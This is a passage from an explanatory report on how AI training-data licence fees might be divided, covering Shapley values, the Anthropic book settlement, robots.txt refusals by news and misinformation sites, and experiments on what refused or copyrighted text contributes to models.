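| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each source has a Shapley value of 3. The newspapers share the credit for the national news because each supplies it first in half of the orderings.

A cruder method is to remove one source and measure how much value the model loses. The model loses no value when either A or B is removed and the other remains, so this method would pay neither newspaper, even though the model needs one of them. Sag's point that a single work adds approximately nothing to a model relies on the same kind of comparison. It can be true of each newspaper without being true of newspapers as a group.

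The next table shows how each rule would divide a fund of 9. In this example, A and B have 100 tokens each and C has 10. Of every 100 citations in answers, A gets 60, B gets 38 and C gets 2.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each source | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tokens | 4.29 | 4.29 | 0.43 |
| Citations | 5.40 | 3.42 | 0.18 |
| Shapley value, with C's language in the test | 3 | 3 | 3 |
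| Shapley value, without C's language in the test | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0 |

Equal shares match the Shapley value here only because there are two newspapers. With ten interchangeable newspapers, equal shares would give C about 0.82, but C's Shapley value would still be 3 and each newspaper's would be 0.6. A source with no substitute therefore does well under the Shapley value, however small it is.

But this is only true if the test measures what the source contributes. If the developer tests the model only in English, C adds nothing, the measured value of the model is 6, and A and B are worth 3 each. A society with 9 to distribute would then pay A and B 4.5 each and C nothing, even though the corpus and the formula had not changed. Whoever chooses the test decides whose text earns money, and a developer that measured value by subscription revenue might reasonably decide that a language with few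 paying users was worth very little.

The Shapley value can also reward copying. If A's owner registered an identical copy of its archive under another name, the three interchangeable newspapers would each have a value of 2. A's owner would collect 4 instead of 3, and B's owner would collect 2 instead of 3. A society using this rule would have to keep detecting duplicates as members learned how the formula worked.

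### Can anyone measure what a text contributes?

An exact calculation requires training a separate model for every combination of sources. Three sources require seven models, ten require 1,023, and thirty require more than a billion, so nobody could do this for millions of individual works.

Kandpal and Raffel describe several shortcuts. One estimates how the model's output would change if a given text were removed from the training data. Another compares the model's behaviour across versions saved during training. In 2025 they judged that many such methods were still impractical for large language models. Comparing the wording of an answer with texts in the corpus takes much less computation, but they doubted that it was accurate enough to decide payments. It could credit an article that happens to resemble the answer rather than the textbook that taught the model the subject.

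Measuring groups of sources is more realistic. Jia and colleagues propose testing samples of each dataset on small models to predict the dataset's effect on a large one. They leave open how well such predictions hold for different kinds of model and more complex tasks. A society would also need a rule for dividing money within each group. It could, for example, measure what all the Welsh text contributed and then give every Welsh book an equal share.

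A small-language archive's effect on a model may be easier to measure than a national newspaper's. Removing most of the text in a small language should have a large effect on tests in that language, while removing one newspaper from a huge English corpus might change the model less than random variation between two training runs does.

Any of these methods would also require developers to record where text came from and how they used it. Existing records are poor. Jia and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets, over 70% of which were missing licence information. They also note that developers may not want to reveal how they select their data, so a society might have to trust calculations by the company that pays the fee.

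### Money that stops at the publisher

All these rules assign money to a text, but its writer may not own the copyright. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports on *A Human Right to AI Remuneration?*, an October 2026 paper by the legal scholar Elena Izyumenko. Izyumenko argues that because creators often transfer their economic rights to publishers, record labels or film studios, stronger copyright may raise these companies' income without raising the creators'.

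Politicians often defend AI payments in the name of creators. In March 2026 the European Parliament called widespread copyright violations by AI companies a breach of creators' fundamental rights. Izyumenko argues that the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects authors' interests, which a fee paid to a publisher doesn't necessarily serve. She considers a levy to support culture and a right to payment that creators would keep even after selling their copyright, and finds weaknesses in both.

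Izyumenko makes a legal argument and doesn't measure how much money creators receive. The public deals suggest they receive little. Only six of the 73 deals in Jia and colleagues' list mention sharing revenue with the people who produced the material, and only one of those gives an amount, $2,500. Reddit had signed data licences worth $203 million by early 2024, and none of that money went to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

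Creators may still get a share of the money when a press release doesn't mention one. A book contract may already entitle the author to part of any licensing income. HarperCollins' authors, for example, receive half of the fee from Microsoft. Newspaper staff may benefit indirectly if licence income helps to pay their salaries. Freelancers who sold all their rights for a single fee are in the weakest position, since a later AI licence gives them neither a royalty nor a salary.

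### Who was left out of the Anthropic settlement?

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, over the company's downloading of pirated books, is a rare public example of how AI money is divided. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (July 2026) covers 482,460 works and divides $1.5 billion, minus costs and lawyers' fees, equally among those with valid claims, so a bestseller earns the same as a monograph that sold 300 copies. Authors and publishers then split each payment, either equally, which is the default for trade books, or according to their contract.

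The first payments, for works whose owners all agreed on the split, were due in the week of 23 November 2026. They come to about $2,200 a title, according to Hershberger (2026) in *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices*. That is around 70% of the total, according to an estimate on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, so the full payment should be roughly $3,150. An author who splits it equally with a publisher would get about $1,575.

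Owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works by April 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites some estimates that fewer than 10% of those eligible take part in most class actions. The administrator collected addresses from writers' organisations, more than 170 publishers and commercial databases, and sent notices that apparently reached owners of 99.5% of the works. A payment of $3,000 also gives people a reason to claim. Unclaimed money goes to the owners who did claim, as with the MLC's leftovers, but little was left over here.

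The success of this search depended partly on who was eligible. A book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. Its owner also had to have registered the copyright in the United States within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) says the pirate libraries held about seven million works, the vast majority of them foreign or unregistered. The eligible list is about 7% of that number, but some of the files were copies of the same title, so the share of distinct books was probably higher.

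The registration rule is based on American law, which allows fixed "statutory" damages, starting at $750 a work in most cases, only for works registered in time. Registration also gave the court reliable evidence of ownership, so it could treat hundreds of thousands of claims alike. But the rule worked against self-published authors who hadn't known about registration and foreign publishers who had no reason to register in Washington. Eight Italian publishers objected, and the judge overruled them because their books weren't on the list.

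Some authors missed out because their publishers had failed to register their books, according to Writer Beware, which also reports that Macmillan promised to pay those it had affected. At the final hearing, an author complained that the list counted a group registration as one work even if it covered several books, according to Courthouse News Service's *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026).

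Language was an obstacle even for some who were eligible. The judge let an author in Mexico, named in the order as Esquivel, leave the settlement after the deadline. She had suffered a stroke, spoke Spanish and couldn't understand the notice, and said nobody had provided a translation. The settlement's website is in English and French.

The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) emphasises that excluded authors keep their legal claims. That is better than losing them without payment. But an author who sues alone has to find a lawyer and, without timely registration, prove an actual loss, and few individual books would justify the cost.

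The settlement doesn't license any future use, and Anthropic must destroy the files from both pirate libraries. The company told the court that neither library had been in the training corpus of any model it had released commercially. So the authors received money for copies that, by the company's account, had no influence on its commercial models. Equal shares made the payments easy to administer because nobody had to measure influence.

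### Could paying creators cost them their audience?

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of a platform that sells both human work and the output of an AI trained on it, as the photo sites Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. In this model, paying creators for data leads the platform to sell less of their work.

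There are two creators, L and H, and H's work is higher quality (q_L < q_H). Consumers' tastes are spread along a line from 0 to 1, with L at 0 and H at 1. At a common price P for human work, a consumer at point x gets a benefit of q_L − P − x from buying L's work and q_H − P − (1 − x) from buying H's. AI output can match any taste exactly, so its benefit is q_AI − P_AI for every consumer. If both creators' work is in the training data, q_AI equals the AI's basic quality plus the average of q_L and q_H. Creators keep a fixed share of their own sales and must cover a fixed cost of staying on the platform. If they leave, they also withdraw their training data.

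When the platform doesn't pay for data, it keeps all the revenue from AI output, so it would like to raise the price of human work and send more customers to the AI. But if L's sales fall too far, L can't cover the cost of staying and leaves, and the AI gets worse. The platform therefore keeps human work cheap enough for L to break even.

If the platform must share AI revenue equally between the creators, L can stay without selling anything. The platform no longer needs to protect L's sales, so it raises the price of human work. The table shows the formulas' results for the example in Luo and colleagues' charts, where q_L = 0.4, q_H = 0.7 and creators keep 30% of revenue.

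| Outcome | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of AI output | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Customers who buy from L | 4.9% | 0% |
| Customers who buy from H | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Customers who use the AI | 60.2% | 92.5% |

The AI is equally good and costs the same in both cases, so the displacement comes entirely from the higher price of human work. Both creators earn more when the platform pays for data, and L's income rises almost fifteenfold. Consumers are worse off, but the total gain to everyone, including the platform and the creators, is larger.

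The result depends on the platform controlling both prices and on creators being able to withdraw their data. Most text licences meet neither condition. OpenAI doesn't set the price of a newspaper subscription, and a newspaper that ends its contract can't remove what an existing model has learned from its articles. The closest equivalent for text would be an online bookshop that also sold books written by an AI trained on its authors' work. Luo and colleagues also find that L regains some sales if customers have to put enough effort into getting what they want from the AI. Their model is theoretical and isn't tested against data, so it shows that payment can displace creators under certain conditions, but not how often this happens.

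It does show a drawback of paying by contribution. With equal shares, L stays on the platform even if L's work does little to improve the AI. If payments depend on contribution, L may earn too little to stay.

### Does payment change what a model learns?

A distribution rule by itself does not change the current corpus. In the earlier example, C gets 0.43 under the token rule and 3 under the Shapley value, but supplies the same 10 tokens in both cases, so the trained model is the same.

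Payment can affect later models by changing who can afford to keep writing. If each unit in the example is worth $100,000, C receives about $43,000 or $300,000. In many countries the smaller sum might support one reporter and the larger one a small newsroom. The corpus will gain text only if C's owner spends the money on new writing or scanning old documents, and a developer then trains on the result. Jia and colleagues hypothesise that the supply of varied, high-quality text will shrink if the people who produce it get nothing. This probably holds better for some kinds of writing than others.

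Jia and colleagues point out that the Associated Press accepted a flat fee for two years, and that under the published terms of such deals, payments don't appear to rise when a developer retrains its model or earns more from it. Kandpal and Raffel suggest paying contributors a percentage of the AI system's revenue instead. This would give writers a continuing income if the product succeeded, and would spare small developers a large upfront bill.

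One objection to compulsory payment is that it could leave only the richest companies able to train large models. By one 2025 estimate, paying people minimum wages to write the training text would have cost eight of ten developers more than 10% of a year's revenue. AI companies' revenues have grown a lot since then, but a new company has little revenue to share or spend.

The choice of payment rule also affects what people write. Payment by the token encourages long articles, payment by citation encourages pages that chatbots often fetch, such as buying guides, and a contribution test encourages whatever the test rewards. These incentives would affect professional publishers most. Readers of local reporting in a small language may be unable to fund it, so its survival could depend on licence fees. Forum users have always written for free, and a payment of 20 cents is unlikely to make them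 write more.

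## Whose text disappears when owners can refuse?

A developer that can take text for free has little reason to pay for it, so owners who want a fee need a way to refuse. Most who refuse use robots.txt. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that its training crawler, GPTBot, would obey robots.txt, and many publishers blocked it within weeks. But most site owners have never added a rule about AI crawlers. If the owners who refuse publish different kinds of text from those who don't, refusals will change the mix of text available for training.

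### How much text have owners withdrawn?

In *Consent in Crisis*, the first large audit, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three open corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They used the Internet Archive's old copies of robots.txt files to see how the sites' rules for crawlers had changed. They counted a domain's tokens as restricted if its file barred at least one major AI organisation's crawler from the whole site. Restricted tokens rose from about 1% of the corpora in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest domains, the restricted share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and among news sites in that group it rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

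The three corpora still contained all this text, because a new rule in robots.txt doesn't remove what a crawler has already collected. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing it in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. They used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages that the AI company Hugging Face selected from Common Crawl for their educational value. They deleted every page from sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages Common Crawl had saved years before the block. The corpus lost 8% of its tokens. The shares of news and science fell and the share of personal blogs rose, but the mix of topics and formats otherwise barely changed.

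Losing 8% of the corpus does little for the sources that remain. Each one's share rises by about 9% (1 / 0.92 = 1.087), so an archive that supplied 0.03% of the tokens would supply about 0.033%, and the model would learn nothing new from it.

More recent counts are hard to compare. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covered the 10,000 most popular websites in November 2026 and at first reported that 25.2% blocked GPTBot. Four days later AnswerIndex cut the figure to 16.8%, because it had counted 715 sites as blocking every crawler when their servers had only refused to show their robots.txt files. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler that can't get the file may assume there are no restrictions.

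### Which news outlets refuse?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected robots.txt files from the million websites most visited by Chrome users. In September 2025, 10.6% of these sites blocked GPTBot completely. The figure was 25.2% for the top thousand sites and 4.0% for shopping sites.

Of 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) had rated for political leaning and factual accuracy, 34.2% blocked GPTBot, but the rates varied greatly.

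| MBFC's rating | Outlets that block GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| Low factual accuracy | 3.7% |

The gap between left and right nearly disappears under a different measure of politics. Ronald Robertson and colleagues had earlier matched half a million Twitter accounts with American voter records, and scored web domains by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 15,200 of those domains and found that 18.5% of sites with a politically mixed audience refused GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one. Partisan sites seem to refuse less often than moderate ones under both measures, but the right seems to refuse less often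 than the left only under MBFC's ratings.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, again using MBFC's ratings. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones used it to block at least one of 63 AI crawlers, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation ones. Over a quarter of the misinformation sites had no robots.txt file. As shares of all working sites, the figures are about 58% and 7%.

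The gap between reputable and misinformation sites opened quickly. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI's announcement, 23% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler. Half did by January 2024, and nearly 60% by May 2025. Over the whole period, the share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Popularity alone did not explain the difference.

But a site's operator can also set its server to block any visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler, even if robots.txt allows it. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for this by requesting homepages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Servers blocked ClaudeBot at 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites, and Anthropic-AI at 18.0% and 10.2%, respectively. Misinformation sites are therefore less open than their robots.txt files suggest, at least to Anthropic.

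### Did refusals change FineWeb?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared text from 2020 with text from 2025 in FineWeb, the larger English corpus from which Hugging Face selected FineWeb-Edu.

| Source of the text | 2020 | 2025 | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets that MBFC rates high for accuracy | 0.46% | 0.26% | apparently all tokens |
| Strongly partisan right-wing sources | 19.3% | 24.8% | not stated |
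| Strongly partisan left-wing sources | 18.9% | 22.4% | not stated |
| Sites with a strongly partisan audience | 27.7% | 31.0% | not stated |

The two middle rows are probably shares of the text from sources with a political rating. They can't be shares of the whole corpus, because they total 38% in 2020, and partisan sources could hardly supply that much of a general web corpus when accurate news outlets supplied less than half a percent. The last row probably has a similar basis. If rated sources supplied 2% of FineWeb, the 5.5-point rise for right-wing sources would equal 0.11% of all tokens.

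The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the change. The last row shows a relative increase of about 12%, but the discussion section gives increases of 54.6% for partisan left-wing sites and 43.5% for right-wing ones. Those figures compare the periods before and after 2023, which may explain some of the difference, but the paper doesn't show how they were calculated.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of AI refusals, because it starts three years before GPTBot. Hugging Face built FineWeb from Common Crawl, so rules directly affect it only if they cover Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, rather than just GPTBot. Between 2020 and 2025, outlets may also have closed or put up paywalls, and Common Crawl may have collected a different selection of pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say they do not infer causation. The evidence shows only that text from accurate outlets fell by about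 as much as one might expect if half of them had left.

### Will models learn more misinformation?

Both studies raise the worry that models will learn more falsehoods if reputable outlets refuse and misinformation sites don't. In the second study, 17% of the 3,971 working sites were misinformation sites. As a rough worst case, if a developer avoided every site with a rule against any AI crawler, 2,018 would remain, and 31% of those would be misinformation sites. These are shares of sites rather than tokens, though, and a developer normally obeys only the rules for its own crawler.

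Several things make the effect on real models less certain. The two studies support each other less than they appear to, because both rely on the same organisation's judgements, mostly of English-language outlets. They also count sites, though one owner may decide for many sites. For example, the three reputable sites with the longest lists of blocked crawlers, 54 each, all belong to the American newspaper company WEHCO Media.

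Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that tests in 2025 found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. But *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a replacement standard, cites evidence from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare that Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had blocked it. A developer that ignores refusals keeps the reputable text in its training data.

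Old copies also remain in circulation. By August 2025, domains had barred Common Crawl from the pages that supplied more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens it collected before 2024. Even deleting a publisher's site from a dataset doesn't remove all its work. After Fan and colleagues removed the New York Times's website, the share of documents with a long passage identical to one on that site fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished the articles. But old copies don't cover events after an outlet refuses, so refusals should affect recent news most.

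Developers' filters also catch a lot of spam. But most of the steps listed in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) don't test whether a claim is true, and a fluent article about a fake cure could pass.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that FineWeb's educational quality did not fall. They scored 10,000 passages from each release since 2015 with the model Hugging Face used to select FineWeb-Edu. The share of text that qualified as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. This is evidence against a general decline in the corpus, but a passage can score well for educational value without being accurate or politically balanced.

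A developer that obeys robots.txt therefore probably now gets less recent reporting from careful outlets and a larger share of its news from unreliable sites. Neither study of news outlets trained a model to test this. Fan and colleagues did train small models, and the one trained without the refusing sites was worse at rejecting claims altered to mislead it, though about as good on general knowledge. Because news is a small part of most web corpora, and developers filter the text after collecting it, the effect could be small on most subjects but still matter for recent politics.

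### Refusal by default

Surveys of popular websites miss most of the web. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German national domains in October 2026. AI training was refused by 0.70% of the German sites, compared with 2.08% of the Polish, 2.94% of the Slovak and 3.82% of the Czech sites. But of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3% refused it.

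The high Czech and Slovak refusal rates come mostly from one company's default setting, so they don't mean that Czechs and Slovaks care more about AI training. Shoptet, which runs online shops for small businesses, appears to have added a refusal to its customers' robots.txt files between August and September 2026. The refusal applies unless the owner changes the setting, and it accounts for 78% of the Czech refusals and 70% of the Slovak ones. Without it, the rates would fall to 0.84% and 0.88%. On any platform where owners have to turn the refusal on themselves, at most 2.1% of sites use it.

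Much of the newly restricted Czech text is therefore probably product descriptions rather than journalism. EU owners may have no training right to sell until they opt out. If a platform's default counts as the owner opting out, which Lawenda says is legally unsettled, Shoptet has given thousands of shopkeepers a training right they can sell, though most of them probably never asked for it. Writers whose platforms add no refusal have given their text away for AI training, perhaps without knowing it.

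Lawenda also found that 4.30% of the working sites in a random sample of registered Slovak domains refused, almost 1.5 times the rate on the list drawn from Common Crawl. Sites that block CCBot rarely get onto such a list, so audits that start from Common Crawl's records, including *Consent in Crisis*, will miss many of the owners who refused early.

### Do small languages lose less?

The best evidence of how refusals affect different languages comes from *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model from Switzerland. The model's developers removed text from any site that blocked at least one AI crawler on a list, and applied each refusal to pages going back to 2013. Their English corpus shrank from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion, or about 8%. Their corpus of other languages shrank from 47 trillion to 45 trillion, or about 4%, and most of that loss was in European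 languages with plenty of text. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the English corpus contained only educational pages.

So far, refusals seem to have slightly increased the share of small languages. It is unclear whether this is a gain, because their speakers may have been less aware of the option to refuse, or may have wanted chatbots to find their pages. Language also isn't the only influence on whether sites refuse. Atalaya AI's *We checked 751 popular sites in Mexico, the US and Canada* (2026), a small survey by a company that sells website checks, found that 20.2% of popular Mexican sites blocked a training crawler, compared with 13.2% of Canadian ones and 29.3% of a mainly American sample.

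An average loss of 4% could also hide severe losses in particular languages. If a language has 200 million tokens online and one newspaper wrote half of them, that newspaper's refusal would halve the supply. The New York Times's reporting also appears on other sites, but a newspaper in a small language may have nobody to republish its work.

### Open to OpenAI, closed to others

Refusals at first restricted OpenAI, the best-known developer, more than others. In April 2024, sites that held 25.9% of the tokens in C4's largest domains barred OpenAI's crawlers, according to Longpre and colleagues. The figure was 13.3% for both Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. A developer little known to publishers could therefore collect more of the web than OpenAI could.

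Licences have started to reverse this. By 2025 the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, the Times of London, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers and blocked those of other AI companies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute such exceptions to licensing agreements. According to Cloudflare data cited in *terms.txt*, GPTBot is both the AI crawler that sites most often block and the one they most often expressly allow.

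Some publishers go further and refuse every crawler they haven't approved. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that the newspaper's owner, Dow Jones, made this change in May 2026. Its list of more than 60 approved crawlers includes search engines and three crawlers from OpenAI, which has a contract with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. A Dow Jones executive said the policy signals to other companies that they must negotiate. The Atlantic admits only crawlers that are covered by a licence or bring it many readers, and Reuters and Time also use lists of approved crawlers.

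So far, only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites refuse all crawlers by default, according to figures that Deck cites from Known Agents, a company that tracks crawlers. But allowing only approved crawlers affects new developers more than blocking crawlers by name does, because it excludes developers the publisher hasn't heard of.

One company's corpus can therefore include a newspaper that another's lacks. OpenAI can use the Journal's articles under its contract. The Apertus developers' rule removes the whole site because the Journal blocks other companies, and this includes articles from years before the first AI crawler. A university project can't afford News Corp's reported price of over $250 million. A licence between a large publisher and a rich developer may thus restore text to the most widely used chatbots but not to open models, which outsiders can inspect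 and adapt.

Small publishers can copy the Journal's robots.txt file, but few also have a contract with a developer, so they must still choose between refusing and having their text used without pay. A collective licence could let them be paid for its use, if developers bought the licence.

Large publishers are also trying to remove existing copies of their articles. In June 2026 the trade body Digital Content Next demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' articles and delete protected material from its archives (Southern, 2026, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*). Deletion would not affect copies that developers had already downloaded, so it would mainly affect researchers and new companies without copies.

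The Internet Archive, which exists to preserve the web, faces a similar problem. Mark Graham, who runs its collection of old web pages, writes in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that the Guardian, the New York Times and Reddit have limited the archive's access because they fear that AI companies collect their text from it. Longpre's and Steinacker-Olsztyn's teams relied on the archive's old pages to trace how robots.txt files had changed, so these restrictions could also make it harder to find out who is refusing.

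## What do models stop knowing when text is left out?

Fan and colleagues found that refusing sites supplied 8% of an educational web corpus. They trained models with and without that text, and they call the difference in test scores the data compliance gap. The gap was close to zero on general knowledge. Most of the tests covered facts that appear in many other places, so the models could have learned from the refused text without scoring higher.

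### Training with and without refused text

Fan and colleagues measured the gap in two ways. First, they trained two models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one with the refusing sites' pages and one without. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by current standards. Second, they took a model trained only on permitted text and put some of the refused text back for the last part of its training. The second method costs less, lets each subject be tested separately, and resembles what a developer would do with a licence bought late in a model's training.

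When both models were trained from scratch, the one with the refused text averaged 42.5% on ten standard tests of school science, general knowledge and common sense, and the one without it averaged 42.8%. The model without the text had the higher average only because of Winogrande, a test with two possible answers to each question, where it scored 57.5% and the other model scored 52.2%. On the other nine tests, the model without the text averaged 41.1% and the model with it averaged 41.4%. Neither difference between the averages is large enough to mean much.

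Fan and colleagues then removed every remaining page from a list of 1,158 news publishers, which cut the corpus by another 4%. The average score was 42.6%, and scores on questions about political claims and changing facts did not fall either. The researchers think other sites had republished the news or covered the same facts. But those questions came from edits to Wikipedia articles and from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, so they covered subjects that many outlets report, not local ones such as a town council.

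The refused text did help with facts from tables and lists, as well as with the misleading claims mentioned earlier. It also helped with medicine. In the second set-up, the researchers put back text from refusing news, medical, or maths and science sites, and got these scores (in %):

| Test and total training | Permitted text only | News added | Medical text added | Maths and science added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
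| Biomedical research questions, 100 billion tokens | 57.4 | 57.2 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| Biomedical research questions, 1.7 trillion tokens | 61.4 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 61.6 |
| Health and science claims, 100 billion tokens | 41.5 | 41.3 | 42.1 | 41.6 |
| Health and science claims, 1.7 trillion tokens | 44.5 | 44.7 | 46.9 | 45.6 |

The medical text added 1.6 points on one test and 2.4 on the other after the longer training, but almost nothing after the shorter training. The effect is probably real but small. It may also be due more to the amount of text than to its medical content, since the medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from the news sites and 1.4 billion from the maths and science sites.

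Some of the medical text is also available elsewhere with permission. BioMed Central, one of the refusing publishers, publishes its articles under open licences, so a developer can get many of them from public archives without crawling its site.

The most direct test of missing knowledge used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that an AI model had written from New York Times articles. The model trained with the refused text answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without it answered 27.5% correctly. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so both models showed little knowledge of the articles. The difference is only 14 questions, which could easily be due to chance.

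### What copyrighted text added in Norwegian

Fewer outlets repeat each fact in a smaller language, so withholding text might matter more. The best evidence comes from Mímir, a project that the Norwegian government commissioned to help it design a payment scheme for authors. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments. The work was led by the National Library of Norway, which has digitised almost every Norwegian book and about 85% of the country's newspapers.

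With the rightsholders' consent, the researchers built a base corpus of 40 billion words and an extended corpus of 82 billion. Only the extended corpus included copyrighted books and newspapers that publishers control. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each corpus for the same number of steps and tested both models on 28 tasks in Norwegian. To find out which text helped, they also gave the base model extra training on separate parts of the copyrighted collection.

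| Text added | Average change from the base model |
|---|---|
| Whole extended corpus, from scratch | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers only | +6.37% |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Non-fiction books only | +3.22% |
| Fiction only | −1.40% |

Newspapers helped about twice as much as non-fiction, although they contained fewer words (9 billion against 12 billion). In the English experiment, by contrast, removing the news made no difference. The results may differ because of the language or because of the experiments' design. The base model was trained for 64,000 steps and each model built from it for 10,000 more, so longer training may explain part of their gain. The extended corpus was also twice the size of the base corpus, partly because the researchers added foreign text to keep the mix of languages constant. The 6.73% therefore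 measures the effect of more varied text as well as copyrighted text.

The poor result for fiction depends on which tests were used. The model trained on more novels produced the most varied prose, but few of the 28 tasks rewarded that. If Norway had based its payments on these scores, novelists would have earned nothing. de la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing and plot comprehension.

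The researchers also repeated the main comparison starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. The copyrighted text made very little difference overall, and the model without it ranked first of the four on world knowledge. Mistral may have already had so much training that more text added little, or it may have already trained on similar material. Outsiders can't check the second explanation because Mistral's developer hasn't disclosed its corpus. Further training on nearly 5,000 example instructions also seemed to narrow the gap.

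After seeing the results, some rightsholders objected to the release of the base models, which had been trained on some of their newspapers under an older agreement. The researchers removed about a billion words and trained new models, which performed as well as the originals. An owner of 2.5% of a corpus may therefore be unable to show that its text affects the average score.

### Do little-read books matter more?

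In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested whether existing commercial models could recall the pirated books in Books3 better than other books. Their sample had 12,916 titles, about half of them in Books3. They took up to 100 short passages from each book, hid a name in each passage and asked a model to supply it. In a passage from *The Lightning Thief*, for example, the model had to supply "Grover" as the name of the character who pulls his feet up onto a branch.

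Simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading, because the collection might contain more of the books that people discuss online. Jia and Nagaraj instead used the fact that it covers some publication years, especially 2011 to 2014, much more fully than others. If models do better on books from the well-covered years, and nothing else about those years explains the difference, Books3 is the likely cause.

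By this method, a book's presence in Books3 raised GPT-3.5's score by 2.8 percentage points, a relative gain of 23% over the average score of 12%. GPT-4o gained 2.3 points, or 21%. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gained between 1.0 and 1.3 points, or 7% to 9%. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed no effect.

The gain was larger for books with few reviews on Goodreads. This makes sense because a model can learn the characters of a famous novel from reviews, summaries and quotations, but the names in an obscure one may appear only in the book itself. *Memorization* (2025) reports that researchers could extract more of a book's text from a model if the book was popular. This is probably because the training data contained more copies of popular books.

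For books with more than 1,000 reviews, however, Jia and Nagaraj found that inclusion in Books3 made models worse, which they call puzzling. The explanation may be that publication year also affects what models learn in ways unrelated to Books3. Many of the most famous old books are out of copyright and available all over the web, so models learn them very well even though Books3 barely covers the years they come from. And GPT-3.5 could hardly have learned about a book published after its training data ended, whether or not anyone had pirated it. Both problems weaken the estimates, though the pattern for little-read books is plausible on other grounds.

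Sag objects in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that the test measures memorisation, which reveals "almost nothing" about how well a model summarises, translates or reasons. That is a fair criticism of the claim that piracy improved the models' performance by more than a fifth. But when a county's only newspaper drops out of a corpus, the model probably loses the ability to recall particular names and events, which is close to what the test measures.

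Books may also teach more general skills. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that a model predicted text less well when Books3 was left out of a later stage of its training. Its authors suspect that the books' careful structure and expert writing had helped, but they didn't test this separately.

### How good are models that train only on open text?

Some developers use only text that is out of copyright or has an open licence, which lets anyone reuse it. This rule excludes far more than robots.txt does, including nearly all recent novels and most journalism.

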